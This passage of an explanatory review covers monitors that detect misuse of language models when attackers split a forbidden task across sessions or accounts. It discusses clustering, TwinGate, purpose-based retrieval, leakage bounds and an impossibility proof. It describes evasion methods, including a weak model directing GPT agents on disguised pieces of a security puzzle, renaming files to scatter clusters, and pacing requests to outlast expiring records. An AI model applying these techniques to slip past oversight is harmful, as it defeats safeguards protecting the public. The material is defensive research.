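The main problem for legitimate users is that most of the evidence in their favour is in their own words. The web developer's requests may mention a client's name, a deadline and a complaint about the colour of a button, but Magnet uses none of these details.

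Letting the monitor read the user's words, however, brings back the problem of telling attackers from legitimate users. Some of the attacks in Azarafrooz's test end with a message claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised security drill, and an attack counts as missed if the monitor accepts this claim. That scoring is reasonable for attacks, but a real security tester who had set off the monitor might send the same message.

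Isak and Dressman want to keep intent as a signal separate from the list, so that a provider can set its own rules for combining the two. This seems right, mainly because the two signals suit different decisions. A filled list is a reason to look more closely at an account. The user's own words can help a reviewer interpret the list, but a stated purpose shouldn't automatically cancel the flag. A long, consistent history of lesson plans is better evidence than one sentence about being a teacher, because an attacker would have to spend months producing that history.

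Intent is also more useful when users have little reason to hide it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time, including for people in distress. A model writes short factual notes on relevant earlier context, which ChatGPT can use in later answers. Someone in distress may say so openly in one message and ask an ambiguous question later. The earlier message is then the best evidence available, and a list of capabilities the user has acquired would not help.

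### Expiry dates and weights

If a monitor's record of a user never fades, it can keep counting against them after the reason for it has passed. *The Violation State* (2026) describes a smaller version of this problem within single conversations. After a request had triggered a copyright refusal, the system refused 117 of the next 120 attempts to generate an image. The refusal rate was 97.5% in the first two minutes and 96.4% after more than five, and it showed no sign of decline over about ten minutes.

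Expiry dates would make the pump engineer much less likely to be flagged. If each entry in Magnet's record lasted 30 days, the engineer would have about a 0.5% chance of a flag in any one month. Over 12 separate months, the chance would be about 5.5%, compared with 93% for a permanent record. It would be somewhat higher than 5.5% after counting periods that start in one month and end in the next.

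Expiry would also help patient attackers. Someone who had one session every 11 days, each covering one capability on the robot list, would never have more than three entries in the record at once. After 44 days they would have all five capabilities without being flagged. They would keep the earlier answers after the entries expired, so the record would list fewer capabilities than they had. Expiry would still slow attackers down, but how much that helps depends on whether the task has a deadline.

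OpenAI keeps its safety notes "only for a limited time", according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*. Losing old notes does little harm when the concern is distress, since a user's state last week usually matters more than their state last year. It could do much more harm when an attacker assembles a project over months, because the monitor could miss the attack.

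Another option is to give the capabilities different weights, which Isak and Dressman leave for future work. A natural weight for a capability is

w = ln(share of attackers who have it / share of legitimate users who have it)

If 90% of attackers and 60% of engineers have asked about motors, that capability gets a weight of about 0.4. If 50% of attackers but only 0.1% of engineers have asked about a rare kind of waterproofing, the weight is about 6.2. The engineer could fill most of the list with common entries and stay far below the threshold. A provider could use its traffic to estimate what share of legitimate users ask about each capability, but it would largely have to guess the share for attackers.

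If an attack consisted entirely of common steps, every weight would be close to zero, and the monitor would clear the attacker along with the engineers.

The right weights also change with the length of the record. In the example, 18% of engineers have a given capability on record after one month and 91% after a year, so the same entry should count for much less in an old account. But if the monitor becomes more lenient as a record gets longer, an attacker can exploit this by using an old account or filling a new one with harmless sessions.

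Some monitors treat heavy use as suspicious in itself. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence against people who copy a model by questioning it at length. Its score starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.15 for a question of at least eight tokens, by up to 0.15 for words such as "explain", and by up to 0.35 as the session gets longer. The threshold is 0.6.

A student who asks long questions containing "explain" could therefore score 0.50 from the wording alone. If the system assumes that a copier has a budget of 1,000 questions, the student would pass the threshold at question 143. The student might hardly notice, because a flag only adds a sentence about an obscure topic to the answers, but the same score would be a very poor basis for closing an account.

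Whether the pieces fit together may be better evidence than how many there are. An attacker's login page and email have to concern the same organisation, while the web developer's pages and emails would mostly be for different clients. In Isak and Dressman's own attacks, the output of one session also sometimes became the input of a later one. Magnet's zeros and ones don't record whether the pieces are connected in these ways.

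To use it, a monitor would have to keep some of the outputs, or at least the names and links in them, which makes the record more intrusive for everyone. A provider might not need to hold that material in readable form. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. But a reviewer who receives only that signal can't tell whether the pages were for one victim or for twenty clients.

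## Monitors that group similar requests from different accounts

A record tied to one account misses anything the user asks from a second account. A monitor can instead compare each new request with earlier requests from all accounts and group those that could be parts of the same project. It could then catch an attacker who uses twenty accounts, even if only the content of the requests connects them. But it could also group requests from twenty people who don't know each other.

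### Finding related requests

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two embeddings, a monitor can scale each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, multiply the numbers in the same positions, and add up the results. The total, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the scaled lists are identical and around 0 for unrelated texts.

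Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If a question about waterproofing a torch is at (0.8, 0.6) and one about sealing a battery box is at (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A request for a birthday poem at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0 with the torch question.

Three systems from 2026 compute an embedding for each new request, use it to find related earlier requests from any account, and decide from the match or the group whether the new request is part of an attack. But ordinary embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so the robot builder's questions about batteries and sensors would be far apart, while two strangers' questions about batteries would be close together.

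### Clusters that collect suspicion

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first built an attack for their monitor to catch. In a 2025 study also led by Davis Brown, a weak model had put small questions to a strong one. In the new attack, the weak model, gpt-oss-120b, managed a group of GPT-5.2 agents. It divided a difficult computer-security puzzle among them and described each piece as ordinary engineering work. Each agent started out unaware of the others.

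The weak model solved none of ten hard puzzles alone and about 37% with the agents' help. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's context at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as earlier attacks.

The new monitor first uses the same standard monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, to give each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It then compares the request's embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of similar requests. The request joins the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one. Comparing a request with 5,000 cluster centres takes far less computation than comparing it with a million stored requests.

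Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. GPT-4.1 mini acts as a judge when a new request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or when the cluster has collected enough suspicion from different sessions. For example, if the system called the judge once a cluster's three highest scores added up to 1.5, three requests scoring 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would be enough, even though each alone might not have led to a refusal. The judge reads the new request with the most suspicious earlier ones and allows or refuses it.

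Because the system rarely calls the judge, about 99% of requests took little longer than with the standard monitor. The other 1% had to wait for the judge, which would probably happen more often to people who do security work than to other users.

Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

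| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

When both caught 85% of campaigns, the clustering system refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard monitor. But its false refusal rate rose as harmless traffic grew. To catch about 85% of campaigns, it refused around 3% of harmless conversations when there were ten for every attack conversation, and 4.3% when there were a hundred.

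A real service would have far more harmless traffic than that. One of the test streams had 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse about 400 harmless conversations, more than the number of attacks.

The monitor also shortened the time to detection from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. The standard monitor in that comparison caught only 68.3% of campaigns, and missed campaigns counted at their full length, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching them sooner.

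Six people then attacked the monitor for two months, with access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files could spread an attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the judge. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false positives. Brown and colleagues responded by searching several related clusters for each request and passing only the most suspicious distinct entries to the judge.

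Keeping the most suspicious entries has the same drawback here as in a buffer for one account, but on a larger scale. In a big cluster, the judge would receive the most alarming requests from thousands of people.

In the exercise, the clusters also unexpectedly grouped ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people tend to reuse variants of the same prompt even after changing accounts. A provider could use this kind of monitor to catch repeated jailbreak attempts even if it was less reliable against carefully divided projects.

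### Training on a hidden purpose

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request. Its system uses two small encoders, which are models that compute embeddings, rather than a language model that judges a group of similar requests. It refuses a request if one earlier request is close enough to it.

Sun and colleagues left one encoder, an existing model, unchanged. They trained the other to place pieces of the same harmful task close together, even when the pieces are about different subjects. The training examples also included the original harmful request, since each piece is often easier to connect to that request than to the other pieces. Leaving the original request out of the training examples made detection much worse.

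The training measures an error, or loss, for each harmful text i in a batch:

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ_p log[ exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·z_j / τ) ]

Here z_i is the text's embedding, P(i) is the set of other texts from the same harmful task, and p runs over that set. The sum over j covers every other text in the batch, harmful or harmless, and τ controls how strongly small differences affect the training.

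Suppose a batch contains a harmful piece, another piece of the same task at a similarity of 0.8 to it, and a harmless question at 0.6. With τ = 0.1, the fraction inside the logarithm is e^8 / (e^8 + e^6), or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.127. If training pushes the harmless question away to 0.2, the loss drops to about 0.002. So the encoder learns to push harmless questions away from harmful pieces and to pull the pieces together.

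Harmless texts never take the role of i, so training doesn't pull them together. When Sun and colleagues treated harmless tasks the same way as harmful ones, performance collapsed. They had expected this, because tight groups of harmless requests could end up too close to the harmful ones.

TwinGate first uses the unchanged encoder to check whether anyone has already made a request almost identical to the new one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the trained encoder to find the closest earlier request and refuses the new one if their similarity is above a threshold.

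TwinGate stores every past request and can match a new one against any of them, including those it allowed. This is necessary because the first piece of an attack always gets through. As a result, TwinGate can refuse one person's request solely because of a harmless question from someone else.

Sun and colleagues built a data set of 3.62 million requests, with about 604,000 independent harmless requests, 250,000 harmless tasks split into pieces, and 8,681 harmful tasks split the same way. They kept a tenth for testing. TwinGate refused at least one piece of over 76% of the harmful tasks, and wrongly refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a stricter test of timing, the first refusal came at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually already received one or two answers.

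A 0.2% rate is low for a monitor that searches everyone's requests, but it is four times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's exchange classifier in live traffic. At that rate, a user who sent 1,000 requests would have two wrongly refused on average. TwinGate can process more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, and at that volume it would wrongly refuse about 290,000 requests a day.

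The speed comes from the small encoders. Even under heavy load, 99% of decisions took less than 300 milliseconds, and TwinGate can run while the main model processes the request. Memory is a tighter limit. One processor can store about six million embeddings, and at full speed that space would fill up in an hour. Sun and colleagues therefore merge similar old entries and discard those that have gone longest without a match. Detection held up well when the store had room for a quarter of the test traffic. A quarter of a week's traffic at full speed would be about 257 million entries. The provider also has to protect the stored embeddings, because they are a record of customers' requests.

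TwinGate reduced a simulated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%. The rate rose to 16% when the attacker rewrote each piece and to 18% when the attacker had full access to the trained encoder. Sun and colleagues report that adapted versions of TwinGate and of cross-account clustering did much worse against matched controls in the later study of unlinkable identities, which had the same lead author.

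### Retrieval by purpose

Liao and colleagues also trained a small encoder, IntentAlign-MiniLM, to give similar representations to questions that serve the same purpose. Unlike TwinGate's, its training did this for the pieces of harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. For a new question, the encoder retrieves up to five earlier ones. A general language model then uses all of these questions to predict what task they belong to and label it harmful or benign.

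The retrieval measure, recall at ten, is here the share of a task's other pieces that appear among the ten closest results, not the share of attacks caught. When Liao and colleagues had another model paraphrase the questions, IntentAlign-MiniLM's recall at ten was 0.649. Tasks averaged six pieces, so that is about three of the other five. The best ordinary embedding model in the comparison scored 0.588, though it is more than 25 times larger.

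The next table shows the results of four language models judging each paraphrased question alongside five retrieved ones. The test had 1,102 questions from harmful tasks and 903 from benign ones.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Benign questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 85.9% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 91.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.5% | 95.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 91.2% | 9.0% |

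The precision looks good because 55% of the questions came from harmful tasks. If 1 question in 1,000 were harmful, Llama 3.1 8B would flag about 117 benign questions for every harmful one.

Retrieving five questions instead of one helped Llama 3.1 8B catch many more harmful tasks but also roughly doubled its false-positive rate. With one retrieved question, its recall was 49.5%, and its published precision implies that it flagged about 4.6% of benign questions.

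Liao and colleagues then tested whether the encoder could still find related pieces in a much larger collection. They mixed the test questions with 50,000 real queries from WildChat, and the closest result belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. That share fell to 77.2% when they added five very similar pieces from tasks with other purposes for each question. Adding every piece of 24 other tasks instead lowered it only to 91.0%.

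The five similar pieces had been chosen using IntentAlign-MiniLM itself, which made the test especially hard for it, but it still did better than the other encoders. Harmful pieces were the most difficult. With both kinds of additions, the first result from each of the five encoders was correct for 51% to 62% of harmful pieces, compared with 88% to 96% of benign ones.

Unrelated chat is therefore a fairly minor problem for this kind of search. It is harder to tell apart people who ask nearly the same questions for different reasons, as professionals in a sensitive field do.

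### Four strangers and an underwater robot

Suppose again that building an underwater robot were forbidden. On the same morning, four people use a chatbot.

- An angler asks how to keep water out of a torch.
- A parent asks what motor would turn a toy boat's propeller.
- A diver asks how a depth gauge works.
- A farmer asks how to control a pump through a 100-metre cable.

A monitor that searches by subject may find nothing in common between these questions, but one trained to search by purpose may retrieve the first three when the farmer asks the fourth. They are exactly the pieces an underwater robot needs, so the group looks like a plan and the monitor blocks the farmer's question about the pump.

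This mistake arises only because the monitor combines questions from different people. The farmer's own history might include many questions about irrigation that would explain the pump question, but a search across accounts retrieves the other three people's questions instead. Liao and colleagues try to reduce such errors by telling the judge to label a group benign if its topics are clearly unrelated and share no task. That instruction doesn't help the farmer, because the pump question fits very well with the others.

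More traffic makes these coincidences more likely. If each of the other three subjects comes up in 1 of every 10,000 requests, the chance that a store of n requests contains at least one about each is (1 − 0.9999^n)^3.

| Stored requests | Chance that all three other pieces are present |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

At its top speed, TwinGate would receive 100,000 requests in about a minute. The monitor still has to select the right three from everything stored, but its encoder was trained to find pieces that fit together.

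Liao and colleagues' results suggest that a substantial share of false flags comes from mixing in other people's questions. In one comparison, they skipped the search and gave the judge five questions from the same task as the new one. The published precision and recall imply that this reduced the share of benign questions flagged from about 9.0% to 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 3.5% to 0.7% for Qwen3-14B. The other two judges also did better.

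The share could be quite different on a live service. Half of the tasks in the test were harmful, so a question the encoder retrieved by mistake often came from an attack. On a live service, nearly all mistakenly retrieved questions would be innocent, so a false flag would more often require a coincidence like the farmer's.

The judge's instructions can also make legitimate users look more suspicious. In Brown and colleagues' system, the judge must treat repeated offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of misuse, and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. This rule makes sense when an attacker uses many accounts. But two hundred students who enter the same security competition will also repeat one another's steps from separate accounts, and the monitor cannot detect that they are classmates.

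With TwinGate, asking again can make things worse for the farmer. If the second question is almost the same as the first, TwinGate repeats its refusal. If the wording is quite different but the purpose is the same, TwinGate may match the second question to the first, which is now in its store. Sun and colleagues found that an attacker's failed attempts made later pieces easier to catch, and the same mechanism applies to a legitimate user who keeps rephrasing a question.

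Someone could also try to cause false refusals by planting requests just before other people make similar ones. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding optimised text to copies of harmless requests, and the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2%. The added text made the planted copies too different from the normal versions to affect them. The test didn't cover planting ordinary, unaltered requests.

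An appeal would also be awkward, because the provider would have to tell the farmer about the angler, the parent and the diver to explain the refusal. A reviewer who read all four questions would find little in them to show whether they came from one person or four.

### Whose traffic counted as harmless

The three false-positive rates count different things and come from very different traffic, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

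| System | Harmless traffic | What the rate counts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters (Brown and colleagues) | Records of AI agents writing code and using websites | Conversations | 1.47% to 4.30% |
| TwinGate | Public collections of chats and instructions, after safety filtering | Requests | Under 0.2% |
| IntentAlign-MiniLM with a judge | Pieces of the harmless tasks in DecomposedHarm | Requests | 3.5% to 14.4% |

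None of the tests includes a group of people who work in a sensitive field. Brown and colleagues' harmless traffic comes mostly from agents that fix software or carry out tasks on websites, so it resembles programmers' work more than security testers' work. Their policy allows defensive security work, but the judge's instructions include a warning that it "can over-block legitimate defensive cybersecurity work", and the test doesn't measure how often that happens. The test also treats security puzzles as forbidden, although thousands of people solve them for practice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they forbid the puzzles only to get realistic attack tasks.

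The filtering in the TwinGate test matters even more. Sun and colleagues removed every harmless request that was labeled potentially unsafe in its original data set, then ran the rest through a version of Llama Guard and discarded whatever it flagged. This kept harmful requests out of the harmless set, but it also removed many of the legitimate questions that safety classifiers tend to flag wrongly, such as a chemist's question about a toxic substance. The 0.2% false-positive rate therefore applies to people whose requests had already passed another classifier.

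Filtering the harmless requests could also have made detection easier, because it left few on sensitive topics, while the harmful pieces came from tasks about subjects such as weapons and fraud. An encoder could do fairly well by learning which subjects are dangerous, without recognising that requests share a purpose. Researchers would need harmless tasks on the same subjects to check whether this happened.

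DecomposedHarm is better in this respect because some of its harmless tasks start much like the harmful ones. That may be one reason IntentAlign-MiniLM's judges had much higher false-positive rates. But Liao and colleagues used the real WildChat queries only to test retrieval and didn't measure how often a judge would refuse those users.

Writing style could also help a monitor tell attacks from ordinary traffic, because language models wrote the pieces of the attacks in all three tests. In a related study of accounts that copy a model, Khilar's classifier distinguished prompts written by a language model from real users' prompts with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. Sun and colleagues reduced the influence of style by having the same models split both harmful and harmless tasks, but their 604,000 independent requests came from other sources.

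Real chat logs also have limits. Khilar used WildChat and had to treat each IP address as an account, although several people can share an address and one person can appear under many by using a VPN. He thinks the most important missing evidence is logs from business customers, which only providers have.

An easier first step would be to add the requests that Campbell and colleagues collected from student defenders to the harmless traffic. Dozens of people at the same event were protecting similar systems against similar attacks, so their questions should fall into the same clusters.

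## A proof of what monitoring requests alone cannot achieve

A better language model could correct some of the mistakes that monitors make when they group requests from different accounts. It might recognise, for example, that a farmer's question about a pump has more to do with irrigation than with an underwater robot. Two groups of researchers have studied the problems that would remain even if a monitor understood every request perfectly. One group worked out how much usefulness a provider gives up by limiting what an attacker can piece together from permitted answers. The other proved that a monitor can't tell from requests alone whether one person or several strangers will receive the answers.

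### Measuring what permitted answers give away

Safety tests usually check whether a model has produced a forbidden answer. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much an attacker learns about the forbidden answer from permitted replies.

Their measure uses the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If that confidence is p before the attacker asks anything and p′ afterwards, then

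leakage = p′ × ln(p′ / p)

Suppose permitted replies raise the attacker's confidence in the correct answer from 10% to 90%. The leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker would still almost certainly pick a wrong answer.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this on 744 questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test about biology, chemistry and computer security. They chose questions that safety classifiers flag when someone asks them directly. A small open model broke each question into smaller ones, put them to a larger model protected by several classifiers, and used the replies to choose an answer. On average, this method leaked more information than PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt to get past the model's safeguards.

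The first version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for biology and chemistry. With Mistral 7B as the attacker's model, splitting up biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for PAIR. The classifier flagged about one exchange in every three splitting attacks, but more than one per PAIR attack. On chemistry questions with the same model, the difference in leakage between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project, so the figures show that information leaks but not how much harm it could do.

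### Why limiting leakage costs usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues then define a guarantee that a provider could aim for. The expected leakage must stay below a limit for every attacker the provider considers possible, whichever k questions that attacker chooses.

Limiting each answer separately is not enough, because leakage adds up. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers can leak up to kε, plus an extra amount when the answers depend on one another. Even without that extra amount, a provider would have to keep each answer's leakage below 0.001 to keep the total below 0.1 over 100 questions.

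One way to meet a limit is to withhold answers at random. In the 2024 version, Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that answers some questions and returns a blank for the rest:

share answered = min(1, ε / L)

Here L is the expected leakage from the most revealing question anyone could ask. If L is 2 and ε is 0.1, the system answers 5% of questions. The same rate applies to legitimate users, so the service is only 5% as useful to them. To keep total leakage below 0.1 over ten questions, the system could answer only 0.5% of questions.

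No company could sell such a service, and a more selective system would withhold only the answers that leak most. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove that in any system that keeps each answer's leakage below ε, the information a legitimate user can gain from one reply is at most ε plus two other quantities. One is how uncertain the user's question would remain for someone who knew what the attacker knows. The other is how much the attacker learns from the reply about harmless answers.

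Suppose building an underwater robot were forbidden. The robot plans wouldn't tell a historian when navies first used submarines, so the bound leaves plenty of room for a useful answer to that question. An engineer who repairs underwater robots needs almost exactly the information the attacker wants, so the bound leaves little beyond ε unless the reply also teaches the attacker something harmless.

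The bound shows that some loss is unavoidable when legitimate users and attackers want the same knowledge. A provider couldn't use it to calculate the loss for a real service, because that would require a complete list of forbidden questions and of what attackers already believe.

The rule for adding up leakage also assumes that the system can't use earlier exchanges, since the attacker can ask each question in a new chat. A provider that could add up what each person had learned would not have to treat everyone's first question as if it were an attacker's hundredth. To keep that total, it would have to know which requests came from the same person.

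### The same requests from one person or four strangers

Sun and colleagues study attacks spread over unlinkable identities. They prove that a monitor can't always tell from the requests whether such an attack is under way. Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the provider.

In the earlier example, an angler, a parent, a diver and a farmer each ask about one part of an underwater robot. Now suppose one person sends the same four questions from four accounts, in the same words and at the same times. Everything the provider can observe about the accounts also matches the first case.

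The monitor receives the same first question in both situations, so it makes the same decision. If the monitor makes some decisions at random, the proof uses the same random numbers in both. When the second question arrives, the monitor has the same history and again makes the same decision. The same holds for the third and fourth questions. If it allows all four, one person has everything needed for the robot in one situation, and nobody does in the other.

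The same reasoning applies to anything the provider calculates from the requests, including embeddings, suspicion scores, activations and draft answers. It also applies to a monitor that keeps training on the traffic it receives. Identical requests give the same results in both situations, so the provider can't tell from them who will combine the answers.

This part of the proof shows that the two situations can look the same, not that they are equally likely. If four new accounts that ask matching questions within a minute are usually controlled by one person, a monitor that flags this pattern will usually be right. Sun and colleagues accept that accounts, timing and network information can give such statistical clues, so they need a further assumption about how closely the attacker's requests resemble everyone else's to calculate how well a monitor can do.

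### The cost of stopping one attempt

Their main result gives the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can reach if it refuses a given number of legitimate requests. It assumes that:

- The attacker plans every request in advance and sends each one once.
- The attacker needs all the pieces of a task and can't get them any other way.
- Each legitimate request in the calculation matches one piece of one task.
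- The monitor knows exactly which piece each request asks for, but the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece.

The last assumption is the crucial one. It means that nothing in the text, the account or the timing makes the attacker's request more suspicious than the matched controls, which are legitimate requests for the same capability.

For each forbidden task, the cheapest defence is to refuse everyone who asks for the piece that the fewest legitimate users want. D is the number of legitimate requests for that piece, added up over all the tasks. It is therefore the cost of protecting every task with certainty. B is the number of legitimate requests that the monitor refuses on average during one complete attack. The lowest possible attack success rate is then

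attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D)

Suppose that underwater robots and weather balloons are both forbidden, and that legitimate users make the following requests during an attack.

| Forbidden task | Legitimate requests for each piece | Fewest |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot | 4, 9 and 30 | 4 |
| Weather balloon | 6, 12 and 15 | 6 |

D is 4 + 6 = 10, so the monitor can stop every attack by refusing ten legitimate requests. If the provider accepts only two refusals on average, B is 2 and the attack succeeds 1 − 2/10 = 80% of the time. The monitor can achieve this by choosing at random, once at the start, either to refuse every request for the two least requested pieces (with 20% probability) or to allow everything (with 80% probability).

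No monitor can do better under these assumptions. To refuse the attacker's request for the rarest robot piece 20% of the time, a monitor must on average also refuse 20% of the four legitimate requests for it, or 0.8 requests. The rarest balloon piece adds 1.2, for a total of two. Refusing a different piece would mean refusing more legitimate requests, because more legitimate users want it.

The monitor should also make one random choice for both tasks. If it chose separately for each, an attacker who would accept either a robot or a balloon would succeed 96% of the time, because the monitor would refuse both only 4% of the time. If one choice covered both tasks, the attacker would succeed 80% of the time.

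A better language model wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect recognition of what each request provides. More traffic doesn't help either. If every legitimate request in the table occurred ten times as often, D would be 100, and the provider would have to refuse 20 requests to get the same 80%.

### A test with 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested real monitors on programming tasks they had generated for the study. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, and the attacker could assemble a working result from individually permitted answers. Of 491 tasks, 262 met these conditions. The main set contains the 91 tasks in which every piece had at least ten matched controls. These tasks have 365 pieces and 11,393 controls in total.

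They allowed a monitor to refuse at most 1% of the matched controls and at most 0.5% of other legitimate traffic, which came mostly from WildChat. They chose each monitor's threshold on one group of tasks and measured the results on another, so a monitor could still exceed these limits in the test.

The table shows some of the results on the main test, in which the attacker sent each request once.

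| Monitor | Attack success | Matched controls refused | Other traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues' monitor, adapted to search all accounts | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| List of pieces already obtained | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of each piece, one record for everyone | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |
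| Perfect knowledge of each piece and of who receives the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Among the practical monitors that stayed within both limits, the adapted version of Chen and colleagues' monitor did best, but it let 97.64% of attacks through. It refused 0.65% of the attacker's requests and 0.64% of the matched controls, so it did hardly better than refusing at random. Because the tasks in the main test had about four pieces each, refusing 0.65% of requests at random would stop about 2.5% of attacks, almost the same as the 2.36% that the monitor stopped.

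The 1% limit explains most of this poor result. On the full set of 91 tasks, D is 1,998, or 17.54% of the controls. According to the formula, a monitor that could refuse only 1% of the controls would leave attack success at about 94%, even with perfect knowledge of each piece. This isn't exactly comparable with 97.64%, because the formula is for the least protected task and the test result is an average. But focusing on the tasks that need the fewest refusals to protect wouldn't help enough, because stopping even a quarter of the tasks would require refusing 2.23% of the controls.

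The monitor with perfect knowledge keeps one record of every piece anyone has obtained, and refuses any request that would complete a task. It stopped every attack but refused 22.34% of the 2,167 controls in that test, because it combined strangers' requests as if one person had sent them all. With hindsight, it could have protected the same tasks by refusing about 17% of the controls. The additional refusals come from having to decide on each request before later ones arrive.

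Sun and colleagues gave this monitor a separate record for each group of requests that the provider could link. It refused no controls and stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new identity for every piece. Only the monitor that was also given the recipient of each answer stopped every attack without refusing anyone. No provider can identify those recipients from the requests, so that monitor serves only as a reference point.

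A second test used 11 families of tasks that had not been used to train the monitors or set their thresholds. The adapted version of Chen and colleagues' monitor let only 2.54% of attacks through, but refused 64.73% of the controls. Sun and colleagues also tried choosing the thresholds afterwards, using the test results. When monitors could refuse no more than 1% of the controls, the lowest attack success rate was still 96.29%, so badly chosen thresholds were only part of the problem.

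### Legitimate users the provider can recognise

The formula changes if legitimate users look different from attackers in some way besides their requests. Suppose requests for a sensitive piece normally come from a few companies that have used the service for years, while the attacker has to use a new account. The provider can then allow those companies and refuse new accounts.

In one of two extreme cases that Sun and colleagues compared, all the controls for a given piece came from a single stable group that the provider could recognise. For one chosen piece of each task, the monitor refused each new group's first request and allowed its later ones. This stopped every attack but refused about 0.80% of the controls, which matches 91 refusals in 11,393, or one for each task.

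In the other case, every legitimate user arrived as a newcomer. The same rule then refused all 1,998 controls for the chosen pieces, or 17.54%. The attacker's requests and the monitor's information about each piece were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how well the provider could recognise its legitimate users.

Real services are probably somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues also generated arrangements in which legitimate users were partly recognisable, and let the monitor refuse 1% of controls. Attack success was typically about 80%, but ranged from 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of arrangements. Repeated attempts reduce the monitor's advantage in the arrangements that favour it.

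Even a low average refusal rate for legitimate users can be unfair to newcomers. A security engineer at a large company might never notice the rule, while a freelancer who signed up that morning would be refused for asking the same question. A provider that reported only the 0.80% average would hide that new customers receive nearly all of the refusals.

### How far the result applies

Sun and colleagues made attackers indistinguishable from legitimate users in their experiments by swapping the two roles evenly, so a monitor was bound to refuse both at similar rates. The experiments therefore show what happens if attackers can blend in completely, but not how often real attackers manage it.

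Language models wrote the controls, so the number of controls for a piece doesn't reflect how many people want it in real life. The share of legitimate requests a provider must refuse to protect a task depends on that demand, because the provider can refuse only the rarest piece. If legitimate users made 10,000 requests for each of three robot pieces and only three for the fourth, the provider could protect the task by refusing the three requests for the fourth piece, or 0.01% of the 30,003 total.

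Sun and colleagues kept only tasks with at least ten controls for every piece, which may have left out many that a per-query classifier could easily block. Stopping a dangerous project with a rare and essential step doesn't require a stateful monitor, since a per-query classifier can refuse that step. The result is most worrying for projects made up entirely of common steps, as many fraud and hacking projects may be.

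They also assumed in the main calculation that no two tasks share a piece. When tasks share pieces, one refusal can protect several tasks. If 80% of the pieces were shared, protecting every task would mean refusing 13.41% of the controls instead of 17.54%, which is still far above the 1% limit.

The results for the adapted monitors are weaker evidence than the proof. Four of the monitors, including the adapted versions of Chen and colleagues' monitor and the cross-account clusters, used a language model with only two billion parameters, which received at most the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the controls, those characters contained only background information, not the question. TwinGate received at most 64 tokens of requests that were typically longer than 1,300 tokens. It still had no useful threshold after Sun and colleagues corrected this, but a stronger model with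 the full text might have recognised the pieces better.

Better recognition would not change the share of controls that the monitor with perfect knowledge refuses, but those refusals could be a small share of all legitimate traffic. In the second test, this monitor refused 25.49% of the controls. If only 0.061% of legitimate requests were controls, as in one of the simulations, that would be about 0.016% of all legitimate requests, which is lower than the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's exchange classifier in live traffic.

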